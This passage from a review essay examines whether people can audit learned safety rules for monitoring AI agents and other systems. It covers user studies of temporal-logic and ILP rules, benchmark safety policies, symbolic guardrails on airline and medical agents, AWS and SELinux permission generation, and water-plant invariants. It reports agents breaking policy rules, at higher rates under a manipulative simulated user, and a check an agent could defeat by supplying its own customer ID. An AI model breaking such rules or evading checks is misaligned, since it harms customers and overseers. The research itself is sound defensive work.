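With ten people and four scenarios, each row has 40 ratings, so a score of 4.97 probably means 39 fives and one four. Across all three rows, participants preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons and rated the two methods equally in the other 19.

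These practitioners liked the rules, but none of them had to predict a verdict or find a planted error. They already knew whether each trace was safe, so they never had to work out whether a verdict was right. A person could give a rule the top score for clarity and still not notice that it lacks a condition.

The largest gap between the rules and the classifier was in how easy they were to modify. Participants suggested exact edits to the rules, but doubted that a few changes to the classifier's prompt would fix one error without causing others. Their doubt is reasonable, but editing rules can have side effects too, and Ma and colleagues do not report testing any of the suggested edits on traces.

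Good ratings also don't guarantee good performance. Siu and colleagues cite a 2023 review of explainable AI experiments in which people performed very poorly even when they reported better understanding and more trust.

### Approving or rejecting a specification

The 2023 experiment by Siu and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its average score of 45 per cent, tested performance directly. Its 62 participants included members of the public and people who worked with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. They looked at positions in a game of capture the flag, in which a blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents that never move. Each position came with STL constraints on blue's plans, and participants chose one of three answers:

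- The constraints guarantee that blue wins.
- No plan can satisfy the constraints.
- Blue can satisfy the constraints and still lose.

Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60 and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. Random guessing would score 33 per cent. But the constraints guaranteed a win in half of the pool, so approving every case would score about 50 per cent, more than the average participant scored.

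Participants tended to approve the constraints. They were right more often than wrong when the constraints guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true when blue could still lose. In a safety audit, wrongly approving rules is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting them, because the approved rules leave a way to fail.

A simplified example shows how it can happen. Suppose the agent wins by reaching a flag without ever going near a red agent, and the constraints are:

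```
F[0,20](at_flag)
G[0,15](not near_red)
```

The first line requires the agent to reach the flag within the first 20 steps, and the second requires it to stay away from red agents until step 15. One plan takes a long detour around the red agents and reaches the flag at step 18. Another passes right beside a red agent at step 17 and reaches the flag at step 19. Both satisfy the constraints, but only the first wins. A reader who considers only the detour will approve the constraints. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan instead of considering every plan the constraints allow.

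Participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence gave almost no warning of mistakes. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were highly confident in both cases. Familiarity was weakly associated with higher scores.

The experiment also compared constraints presented as a formula, as indented English text and as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. The text had no unfamiliar symbols, so they can't have been the only problem. Longer and more deeply nested constraints were not significantly harder either, but all the constraints were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

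Siu and colleagues also reviewed papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent. Of the 25 that claimed people could interpret their specifications, three cited relevant social science and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

### Working through examples first

In a 2024 follow-up, Siu and colleagues tried to improve performance through active learning, in which students work on problems instead of only reading. They used a simpler game where one agent had 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one space of a red player. Participants judged whether the constraints guaranteed a win. With two possible answers, guessing would score 50 per cent.

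One group answered after reading the constraints. The other two first had to draw paths for the agent that satisfied the constraints. They had to draw three winning paths before approving the constraints, or one losing path before rejecting them. In one of these two groups, software checked whether each path satisfied the constraints.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
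| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, and the differences between the groups were not significant. These figures exclude eight participants who gave up. With about 14 people left in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. Still, doubling the time people spent did not make them reliable.

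The rise from 45 to 65 per cent between the two experiments is smaller after adjusting for guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, the first result is about 18 and the second is 30. The follow-up also used a different game and longer constraints, so the remaining difference has no clear cause.

Drawing paths may even have encouraged participants to look for ways to win when they needed to look for ways to lose. Three winning paths don't prove that a specification is sound, because a single losing path is enough to prove it faulty. Participants who approved faulty constraints were more likely than those who rejected them to have drawn paths that satisfied the constraints. They understood the constraints well enough to find winning paths, but then stopped looking for a losing one.

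One participant had a better strategy. This person imagined that the robot wanted the red players to catch it, checked whether the constraints would stop it, and only then checked that the robot could reach the goal in time. A safety auditor should likewise look for the worst behaviour that the rules permit.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

People need to know what a formula means before they can judge what it guarantees. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how students and researchers misunderstand linear temporal logic, which lacks the numerical time limits of STL. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

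| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students from a later year | 24% | 47% |

The questions had produced the most revealing mistakes in an earlier round, so participants would probably make fewer errors on ordinary formulas. But every participant had some training, which many auditors would lack.

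The most common writing mistake was to leave out an "always". The earlier rule about stolen credentials shows how much this can matter:

| Formula | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| `G(reads_credentials → G not contacts_outside_host)` | Contacting an outside host at any time from the moment the agent reads credentials |
| `G(reads_credentials → not contacts_outside_host)` | Contacting an outside host in the same step as reading credentials |
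| `reads_credentials → G not contacts_outside_host` | Contacting an outside host at any time, but only if the agent reads credentials in the very first step |

If the agent reads the credentials at step 3 and contacts the host at step 7, only the first formula detects the theft. But a person could easily describe all three formulas as "no outside contact after reading credentials".

Participants also misread "until". In this logic, "A until B" requires B to happen eventually, but about half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 later students missed this at least once. For example, if a robot must avoid blue areas until it reaches green, standing still for ever violates the formula, even if the robot never enters a blue area. An auditor who overlooked this would not expect the resulting alarm.

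The higher error rate for writing is especially worrying for an auditor, because someone who correctly reads a faulty formula may still introduce a new fault when repairing it.

A good interface can help with simpler tasks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic successfully used an interface to describe an agent's behaviour as temporal-logic queries. However, some participants ignored the constraints in a query, or confused an agent being behind another car with a car being behind the agent. Describing one kind of behaviour is also much easier than deciding whether a formula rules out every kind of failure.

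### Learned rules that help people

The results are more encouraging for short rules without time limits. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard that he called ultra-strong machine learning. A system meets it if people who study what the system has learned do better on new cases than people who study only the training data. Later experiments measure this as:

effect of the rules = accuracy after studying the rules − accuracy after studying only the examples

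A positive effect means that the rules helped, and a negative one means that people would have done better without them.

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) applied this standard to ILP. In its second experiment, participants could not work out a relation based on "grandparent" from examples alone, but they could correctly apply the definition an ILP system had learned. This was the first demonstration that a machine-learning system could meet Michie's standard.

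Their first experiment looked at what makes such definitions hard to read. It tested 78 students who had taken a course in Prolog, the programming language whose notation ILP rules usually follow. With "if" and "and" written out, one of the rule sets was:

```
p(A,C)  if p1(A,B) and p1(B,C)
p1(A,B) if father(A,B)
p1(A,B) if mother(A,B)
```

Here `p1` means "parent" and `p` means "grandparent", but the students had to work this out. They answered seven questions about each rule set and suggested a meaningful name for `p`. Students who recognised "grandparent" averaged 6.6 correct answers, and those who gave `p` a wrong name averaged 5.0. The gap was larger for "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself, with averages of 5.8 and 3.1. Only 32 of the 78 students found the right name for that one.

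Stronger students may have been better at both tasks, so these figures don't prove that a good name improves understanding. In the pilot study, however, some computer science students wrote names next to the rules before answering, without being asked. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that anonymous predicates and the complexity of the rules both affect comprehension. If a rule learner invents predicates for a safety monitor, an engineer should therefore try to name each one before anyone audits the rules. If she can't find a suitable name, the predicate may not correspond to anything an auditor could check.

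Defining an extra predicate can also make a rule set much shorter. "Great-grandparent" takes eight rules with only "father" and "mother", but three if the rules also define "parent". Surprisingly, there was only weak evidence that this improved scores, and only in one version of the experiment.

### Learned rules that do harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that a correct rule can also make people perform worse. They first taught people rules for noughts and crosses, but three trials showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. They then used the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses but which people are less likely to recognise. Players take turns to claim territories, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

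An ILP system learned rules for winning from different positions, and the researchers turned them into text and pictures. The rules refer to pairs. A pair is two of a player's territories that need only one more free territory to win. The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player completes the other.

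The rule for winning in three moves is longer, with seven clauses when written out in full. You make a move that gives you exactly one pair, which your opponent has to block, and the two-move rule must then apply to the resulting position.

The main comparison involved 58 people with average initial scores. Half saw the explanations during training, and the other half saw only which moves were correct. The explanations made no clear difference to performance on positions that players could win in one move, improved it on two-move wins and worsened it on three-move wins. If the explanations had no effect, a benefit this large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and harm this large about 0.5 per cent of the time. The evidence for harm is therefore stronger, and testing three kinds of position made it more likely that at least one difference would arise by chance.

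Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. A rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less mental effort to apply than solving the problem directly. Players can see an immediate win without the one-move rule, so it saves them no effort. The three-move rule is too long to learn, and people who remember only part of it may play worse than people who never saw it.

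This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it independently, because Ai and colleagues estimated how many clauses people could learn from participants' written descriptions of their strategies, then used that estimate to explain the results of the same experiment. The estimated limits of about two clauses for the general group and four for students should not become a design rule for safety monitors, especially since an auditor can keep the rules in front of her.

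The order in which people learn rules can matter too. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight. Participants did better when they learned to merge two sorted groups before learning to sort than when they learned in the reverse order. Explanations of the learned rules also helped people improve their strategies. An audit tool could similarly introduce the predicates before the rules that combine them.

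### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier experiments, researchers had to design the explanations by hand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried using language models to translate learned rules into ordinary language. The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit, and the ILP system had learned to choose the test that splits the remaining suspect parts most evenly. With eight suspect parts, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives about 0.54 bits. Participants scored more points for choosing more informative tests.

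Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 received no explanation, 62 received explanations written by language models and 42 received short explanations written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two similar tasks, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

The short expert explanations did seem to help among the 56 participants with the best initial scores. Those who read them chose better circuit tests than either of the other groups. Ai and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because their planned comparison had found no effect, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

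Language models acting as judges also scored the generated explanations higher than templates from earlier experiments, even though the templates had helped people and the generated explanations had not. The judges gave higher scores to explanations with more context and detail, which may have made the explanations harder to use. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones might write better explanations. Developers choosing among explanations would still need to test them on people, because a high score from a model did not predict that people would learn from the explanation.

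### Why the results differ

The experiments differed greatly in how much people had to consider. AutoSpec's readers followed one verdict on one trace. Participants in the "grandparent" experiment applied a definition to one case at a time. Readers of STL constraints had to consider every plan the constraints allowed.

A reader can apply the rule that flags a deletion unless the target is a temporary file by checking two predicates. But before approving the rule, she has to work out which dangerous actions it fails to flag, and the rule doesn't list them. With timed constraints, the number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent that can move in four directions at each of 30 steps has 4³⁰ possible sequences of moves, or more than a billion billion. A reader can't check them one by one, so she has to reason about all of them together or search for one where the rule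 fails.

The language of the rules also differed, and none of these experiments varied the language and the task separately. Two results suggest that the task matters more. First, when Greenman and colleagues asked 57 students whether a temporal-logic formula accepted one particular trace, only 64 of 513 answers, or about one in eight, showed a misconception. The students were reading the same kind of logic as in the translation questions, but had only one trace to consider. The comparison with the STL results is imperfect, because the students were taking a logic course and their formulas were much shorter than most of the STL constraints. Second, replacing STL symbols with English text did not significantly improve accuracy.

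Rule length can also matter when the task stays the same. People in the Island Game chose one move at a time with either rule, but the short rule helped and the long one did harm. In the first STL experiment, the number of symbols had no significant effect, perhaps because most of the constraints were already too difficult. Node count, which researchers often use as a proxy for readability, therefore can't show whether a person will find an error in a tree.

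How rules fit together may also affect how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment that compared separate if-then rules with a chain in which each rule applied only if none of the earlier ones did. People who read the separate rules were three times as accurate in describing what the model would do. Readers of the chain had to keep track of every earlier condition to understand a later rule.

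The experiments suggest that people can use a short rule with well-named predicates to understand or predict a single verdict. They provide little evidence that people can read a complete set of learned safety rules and find what is wrong with it.

### A fair test for auditors

To find out, researchers would have to give people faulty monitors and see whether they could repair them. A useful experiment would have at least three groups of auditors, all with the same traces, time limit and software for testing new cases.

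| Group | What auditors can inspect |
|---|---|
| Readable rules | The learned rules and their verdicts |
| Hidden rules | Only the verdicts of the same rule set |
| Opaque classifier | The verdicts and scores of a neural network trained on the same traces |

The difference between the first two groups would show how much reading the rules helps, because both groups have the same monitor. Comparing the first group with the third would show which monitor is easier to audit in practice. AutoSpec's user study could not separate these effects, because its two methods differed in accuracy as well as readability.

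The planted faults should match across the monitors, so researchers need to define them by behaviour. Suppose the fault is that a monitor misses the deletion of log files from a temporary folder. Researchers could plant it in the rule set by making the exception for temporary files too broad, and in the network by labelling such deletions "safe" in the training data and retraining it. They would then check on new traces that both monitors miss a similar share of these deletions.

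The experiment should include several kinds of fault:

- an exception that is too broad
- a condition that causes false alarms
- a threshold that is slightly wrong
- a predicate whose detector does not match its name
- a hazard that no rule covers

The last kind would probably be the hardest to find, since every rule on the page could be correct. The tendency to approve would also make this kind the easiest to miss.

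Experiments with human auditors should leave out faults that software can find by itself. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes an experiment in which automatic checks found every structural fault planted in sets of rules, such as a rule that can never fire because of the rules around it. When language models reviewed code and prompts containing 64 rules, they found a rule of this kind in only two or three of ten cases. Human auditors should spend their time on faults that take knowledge of the world to find, such as whether a log file matters.

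Some monitors should contain no planted faults, and auditors should lose points for reporting sound rules. Otherwise, an auditor could find every fault by reporting every rule. Suppose four rules in a set of 12 have planted faults. An auditor who reports six rules, including three of those four, has a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.50. Learned rules may also contain errors that nobody planted, so independent experts should check her other three reports before counting them as mistakes.

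Auditors should also repair the faults they find, and researchers should then run the repaired monitor on traces that the auditors have not seen. A successful repair catches the log deletions that the original monitor missed without blocking ordinary clean-ups. Auditors in the readable group would edit the rules, and those with the network would add labelled examples and retrain it. The hidden-rules group could report errors but not edit the rules, so it would take part only in the search for faults.

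*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 43 participants in which people understood a model better when they could edit its decision-tree rules than when they could only read them. But the 14 people in a pilot study had trouble choosing thresholds, and most preferred rules that made sense to them over suggested rules that were more accurate. An auditor might therefore feel more satisfied with a monitor after making it worse, which is why the test on new traces matters.

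Auditors should also give their confidence in each judgement. If their confidence predicts their accuracy, an organisation can get a second opinion on the judgements they are unsure about. If they are just as confident when they are wrong, as the formal-methods experts were, the organisation will need several people to check every rule independently.

The experiment would have to be much larger than AutoSpec's user study. Each group needs about 90 independent attempts to have the usual 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 70 per cent from one of 50 per cent. Giving each person several faults to find would reduce the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The participants should know the domain and have time to practise. Siu and colleagues also suggest trying people whose jobs involve finding loopholes,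 such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.

Further groups could test ways to help auditors. Siu and colleagues propose software that shows people edge cases, such as traces that only just satisfy a formula. They also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is, to counter the tendency to approve. The examples could come from the learner described earlier that finds traces on which two formulas disagree. For the faulty capture-the-flag constraints, it could show the auditor the plan that passes a red agent at step 17. She would then only have to decide whether that plan is acceptable, which is much easier than deciding whether the constraints are safe.

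## Surveys of safety requirements and rule sets already in use

Some of what people want from a safe agent may be impossible to write as rules. Hong, She and colleagues looked for written requirements in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026). They searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 that test the safety or security of tool-using language-model agents, leaving out robotics and reinforcement learning. They used a language model to discard papers that proposed no benchmark, then read the remaining 301 and kept 80.

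| What the benchmark tells the agent about safety | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 |
| General goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" | 19 |
| Checkable rules for everything the agent does | 5 |
| Checkable rules for a single task | 2 |
| Unclear from the paper | 5 |

In the first two groups, which make up 85 per cent of the total, the agent has to guess what the developers meant. In one benchmark, it is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, although nobody has told it that safety comes before the user's request. The developers' labels can also conflict. In a benchmark for customer-management software, the developers label a question about whether a sales lead is qualified as a privacy violation in one task but require the agent to answer an almost identical question in another, so no sensible rule fits both labels.

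All five benchmarks with agent-wide rules test agents with a narrow job, such as handling airline bookings. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules. This suggests that few researchers have tried to write them. It may still be possible, since Ma and colleagues started from expert rules for agents that run code.

### Which requirements become rules

Hong and colleagues then asked which requirements ordinary program code could enforce. They chose two of the five policies, for an airline agent and an in-car voice assistant. They also had language models write a policy for an assistant that handles medical records, because its benchmark had none.

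| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Car | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

The study's headline figure of 74 per cent is a share of 126 requirements from three policies, not of the 80 benchmarks. For the two policies that people wrote, the share is 86 per cent (59 of 69).

Of these 93 rules, 88 can be enforced by comparing a tool call with a database, restricting its format, asking the user to confirm, or showing a fixed message. The other five need temporal logic or a way to track where information goes. Rules that check one event at a time, like AutoSpec's, may therefore cover most of what such policies require, but agents with broader tools probably face more dangers that develop over several steps.

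The airline policy forbids cancelling a booking once the customer has flown any part of it. This becomes a rule easily, because the airline's database records which flights have left:

`dangerous if cancels_booking and any_flight_flown`

The same policy forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code can detect the offer, but it can't reliably decide whether "your delay cost me a night in a hotel" is a request. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, an earlier draft of the study, proposed allowing compensation once the customer mentions the word. Both rules are easy to read, but they misapply the policy. The first would block compensation for a customer who writes "I would like compensation", and the second would allow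 it for one who writes "I don't want compensation, I want my suitcase".

The other requirements that were hard to express as rules concern the agent's tone, made-up information, and the order of steps in a conversation. A network could estimate a predicate such as "has asked for compensation", as in the mixed designs described earlier, but the rule would then inherit the network's errors.

### What enforcement did to the agents

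Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the checks. In both conditions, the agent had the full policy in its instructions, and a language model played the user. The table's third column gives the share of runs without checks in which the agent broke at least one enforceable rule.

| Tasks | Model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Success, no checks | Success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
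| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, 50 tasks with a manipulative user | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks on, the violation rate was zero in every row, but it had to be, because the same code counted the violations and blocked them. The car benchmark's separate measure of policy compliance, which relies partly on a language model as judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97. This is better evidence that the checks worked.

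Task success did not fall in any comparison. The gains for the car and the medical records were statistically significant, but those for the airline were not. Hong and colleagues think the agents did better because a blocked action returns an error message that gives the reason, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result. The medical gain is less certain, because with the benchmark's original, more basic tools the agent succeeded in 64 per cent of tasks without any checks, which is not significantly different from 67 per cent. Current models would probably break fewer rules than GPT-5, just as GPT-5 broke fewer than GPT-4o.

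A check can also depend on the agent it is supposed to restrain. The checked version of the cancellation tool confirms that a customer owns a ticket by comparing the ticket's owner with a customer ID supplied by the agent. If the agent copies that ID from the booking, the check will pass for anybody. An engineer could prevent this by taking the ID from a login that the agent cannot influence.

### Cloud permissions from recorded activity

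People or language models wrote all of those rules in advance. Some tools already in use derive readable rules from logs instead. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced one that generates permission policies from what a program has actually done. It addresses a common problem, which is that administrators give programs far more access than they need. According to the documentation, AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, it works like this:

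1. The administrator selects a role, which is the identity under which a program acts, and a period of up to 90 days.
2. The software searches the activity log for the actions and services that the role used.
3. It produces a policy template that permits those actions. For some services it can identify only the service, so the administrator has to add the actions.
4. The administrator edits the template, for example by specifying which resources the role may touch.
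5. The administrator attaches the new policy to the role and removes any broader ones. If the old policies stay, the role keeps its old permissions.

The log does not give the software action-level information on data events, such as reading a particular stored file, and it does not record the passing of a role to another service. AWS also notes that the software reviews denied actions, so an administrator should check whether the template includes anything the role tried to do and was rightly refused.

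Rare but legitimate work is a bigger problem. A job that runs once a year has about a 25 per cent chance of falling within a given 90-day period. A role that restores backups after a disaster may have no recorded activity at all. If the administrator accepts a template without the restore action, the cloud service will block the restore when the company needs it.

### Turning refusals into permissions

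SELinux is a security system for Linux that labels every process and file and refuses any access that no rule permits. Its companion tool, audit2allow, learns from those refusals. The manual page for *audit2allow* gives an example in which a program labelled `myapp_t` tries to read a file labelled `etc_t`. SELinux refuses and logs the attempt. The tool reads the log and writes a rule that would have allowed it:

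`allow myapp_t etc_t:file { getattr open read };`

The administrator reviews the rule, compiles it into a policy module and installs it. The program can then read every file labeled `etc_t`, although it may have needed only one. The manual warns against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" that the tool recommends. Red Hat's *Allowing Access* works through a similar example and warns readers not to use it in production.

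Often the refusal is a sign that something else is wrong. Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* advises administrators to look for a wrong label before they turn to audit2allow. Its example is a website that someone has moved to a non-standard folder, where files have the general label `var_t`. SELinux then stops the web server from reading its own pages. The administrator could repair this in either of two ways:

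| Repair | What the web server can read afterwards |
|---|---|
| Relabel the site's files as web content | The site |
| Accept a generated rule for `var_t` | The site and every other file labelled `var_t` |

Red Hat adds that a program that requests major privileges may have been compromised. If it has, an administrator who runs audit2allow on the denied requests and accepts the resulting rules gives the attacker permission to continue.

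In effect, audit2allow treats every refusal as a false alarm. AutoSpec also loosens rules in response to false alarms, but it checks each edit against labelled examples of danger. With audit2allow, only the administrator can notice that a new permission is too broad.

### What administrators do with such rules

*Playing in the Sandbox* (2025) found very little work on how usable sandboxing tools are. The closest was a study by Schreuders and colleagues of SELinux and two similar systems. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) reports that this study revealed many usability problems in SELinux.

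Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017), in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, studied how administrators respond when a system denies someone access. Administrators often granted too much access, and about 38 per cent of the cases introduced a security misconfiguration. The study covers access problems in general, so the figure is not an error rate for generated rules, but it shows how people tend to respond when access is denied.

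Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues (2015) examined finished rule sets in *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild*. Android 5.0 required an SELinux policy for every process, so phone makers had to write rules for their own additions under time pressure. Google's reference policy had 4,096 "allow" rules, while the policies on eight commercial devices had between 4,748 and 15,921.

Many of the added rules gave access to default labels, which group unrelated resources. Others seemed to have no effect, such as permission to execute a file without the other permissions needed to run it. Reshetova and colleagues inferred from the rules themselves that audit2allow was a plausible cause of both problems, but forgotten test rules would explain some of them equally well. They found little direct danger. Untrusted apps gained access through a default label in only one case, which involved some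 unlabelled parts of the file system.

Excessive permissions can last for years because nobody complains about them. A user who can't open a file calls the administrator within minutes, but *Multiview*, a system for diagnosing such refusals, points out that people may notice an excessive permission only after someone exploits it. Records from daily use therefore contain many false alarms and very few missed dangers, so nobody can calculate recall from them. There is also no control group, so a company that adopts generated policies and has no known breach for a year can't tell whether the policies worked, nobody attacked, or an attacker got in unnoticed.

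### Refusing the unknown or letting it through

The tools from AWS and SELinux learn what to allow, so the system refuses any action that no rule covers. AutoSpec and World2Rules learn what is dangerous, so a monitor that uses their rules allows any action that the rules don't cover. Constraint learning can produce either kind of monitor. The boxes that Baert and colleagues drew around expert behaviour worked as an allow-list until pruning removed most of the clauses.

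The better default depends on how often an agent does something new and how much harm it could do. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a month that are unlike anything in its log, and one of them is dangerous. An allow-list refuses all 200. If each of the 199 needless refusals takes five minutes of someone's time, the total is about 17 hours. Danger rules that cover none of these actions avoid that delay but let the dangerous one through. The allow-list is therefore better if that action would do more harm than losing 17 hours of work, as deleting a customer database certainly would.

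This calculation assumes that the reviewer checks every refusal carefully. Someone who has approved 150 harmless requests in a row may approve the dangerous one too. The company then suffers both the interruptions and the damage. If each approval becomes a permanent rule, as with audit2allow, the monitor will also allow the same action next time.

Refusing an action can itself be dangerous. An emergency shutdown or a restore from backup may never have occurred in the training log, so an engineer who uses an allow-list has to add such actions by hand. Engineers who use danger rules likewise have to add hazards that have never happened.

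An allow-list can also refuse a new action only if its vocabulary distinguishes that action from those already allowed. If a cloud role has deleted temporary files, "delete" appears in its log. An allow-list built from that log would also let the role delete the only backup, unless the administrator restricts the permission to certain folders. Low coverage is therefore a problem whether the default is to allow or to refuse.

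An airline agent with 16 tools should rarely take a new action, so an allow-list would require few approvals. A coding agent takes new actions all the time, and its users would soon tire of approving them.

Android combines the two approaches. Its SELinux policy includes "neverallow" rules, which define what no policy may permit. One bars every process except the startup process from changing certain security-sensitive files. If a phone maker adds a permission that conflicts with a "neverallow" rule, the policy will not compile. Since version 5.1, phone makers may not change Google's set of these rules. The same arrangement would suit permissions learned from an agent's traces. Software could propose thousands, and an auditor could concentrate on a much shorter list of prohibitions that none of them may break.

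### Rules learned at a water-treatment plant

Researchers can count missed dangers if they create the dangers themselves, as they have at Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working purification plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. *Learning from Mutants* (2018) describes learning invariants, which are conditions that always hold in normal operation, by altering the plant's control code. Engineers had also written invariants by hand. In an example from *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), when a certain valve is open, the flow meter beside it must show that water is moving.

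Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, learned such rules from logs of normal operation in three steps:

1. They generated the vocabulary from the data. It contained the states of pumps and valves, typical changes in each sensor reading, and the readings at which pumps and valves switched. This produced 195 predicates.
2. They searched for rules of the form "whenever X holds, Y holds" that had no exceptions in five days of logs. X and Y also had to occur together often enough to make a coincidence unlikely.
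3. They used two more days of normal logs to choose how often was enough, so that the rules raised few false alarms.

They then tested the rules on four days of logs that included 36 types of attack. For comparison, they used 38 handwritten rules and a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings and raises an alarm when the real ones differ too much. The strict and loose versions in the table were tuned to false-alarm limits of 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. The last column is calculated from the measured false-alarm rates.

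| Detector | Number of rules | Share of attack data flagged | Average share per attack type | False alarms per day, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 38 | 76% | 30% | about 440 |
| Learned rules, strict | 5,805 | 71% | 30% | about 26 |
| Learned rules, loose | 17,737 | 79% | 49% | about 104 |
| Neural network, strict | none | 7% | 6% | about 35 |
| Neural network, loose | none | 62% | 10% | about 490 |

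The learned rules did much better than the network on the same test, using the same training logs. This is close to the comparison missing from the agent experiments. However, the network was only one design from 2019, and it was trained to predict sensor readings rather than to classify attacks, so a modern detector might do as well as the rules.

Feng and colleagues also report that the loose rules detected 31 of the 36 attack types, compared with 15 for the hand-written rules. This exaggerates the difference, because they count a type as detected if a detector flags its data at more than five times that detector's own false-alarm rate. The loose rules therefore had to flag only 0.6 per cent of an attack's data, while the hand-written rules had to flag about 2.6 per cent. The averages in the table do not have this problem, and they still favour the loose rules.

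At a second testbed, for water distribution, a hand-written rule required a valve to be off whenever a tank's level was below 60, and it raised 55 false alarms. The learned version set the limit at about 59.04 and raised none. Another learned rule requires two pumps to be off whenever a third is off. It flagged 95 per cent of the data from a pump attack that no hand-written rule covered.

Each learned rule is readable, but hardly anyone would read all 17,737. At one minute per rule, an auditor would need about 296 hours, or more than seven working weeks, compared with 38 minutes for the 38 hand-written rules. Earlier experiments also gave little reason to think that people can judge even a short set of rules as a whole.

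Reading rules does catch some mistakes. To illustrate hand-written rules, Feng and colleagues explain that the inlet valve should be open when the tank's level is low, but the rule they print requires it to be open when the level is high. This is presumably a misprint, and anyone who knows how a tank works can spot it, but an auditor skimming thousands of rules could easily miss one like it.

The learned rules also leave out rare conditions. X and Y had to hold together for more than 8 per cent of the training log in the loose version, and more than 32 per cent in the strict version. A pump that runs for an hour a day is on about 4 per cent of the time, so neither version could contain a rule about what must be true while it runs. Feng and colleagues warn that the rules may also raise many false alarms if the logs cover only part of the plant's normal operation.

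Later work on SWaT has looked for smaller sets of rules with a clearer basis. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) derived two invariants from what the plant is supposed to do, and used them to detect two attacks on the real testbed. In one attack, someone opened a tank's inlet valve by hand when the level was already above 800 millimetres. The paper suggests overriding such commands when the level is too high, which would turn the monitor into a shield.

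*INVARLLM* (2024) uses a language model to help extract physical equations. One of them is:

rate of change of the tank's level = C₁ × flow in + C₂ × flow out

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants. An engineer can check this equation without logs, because C₁ must be positive and C₂ negative. She can also see what it would miss, such as an attacker who falsifies the level and both flow readings so that they still agree.
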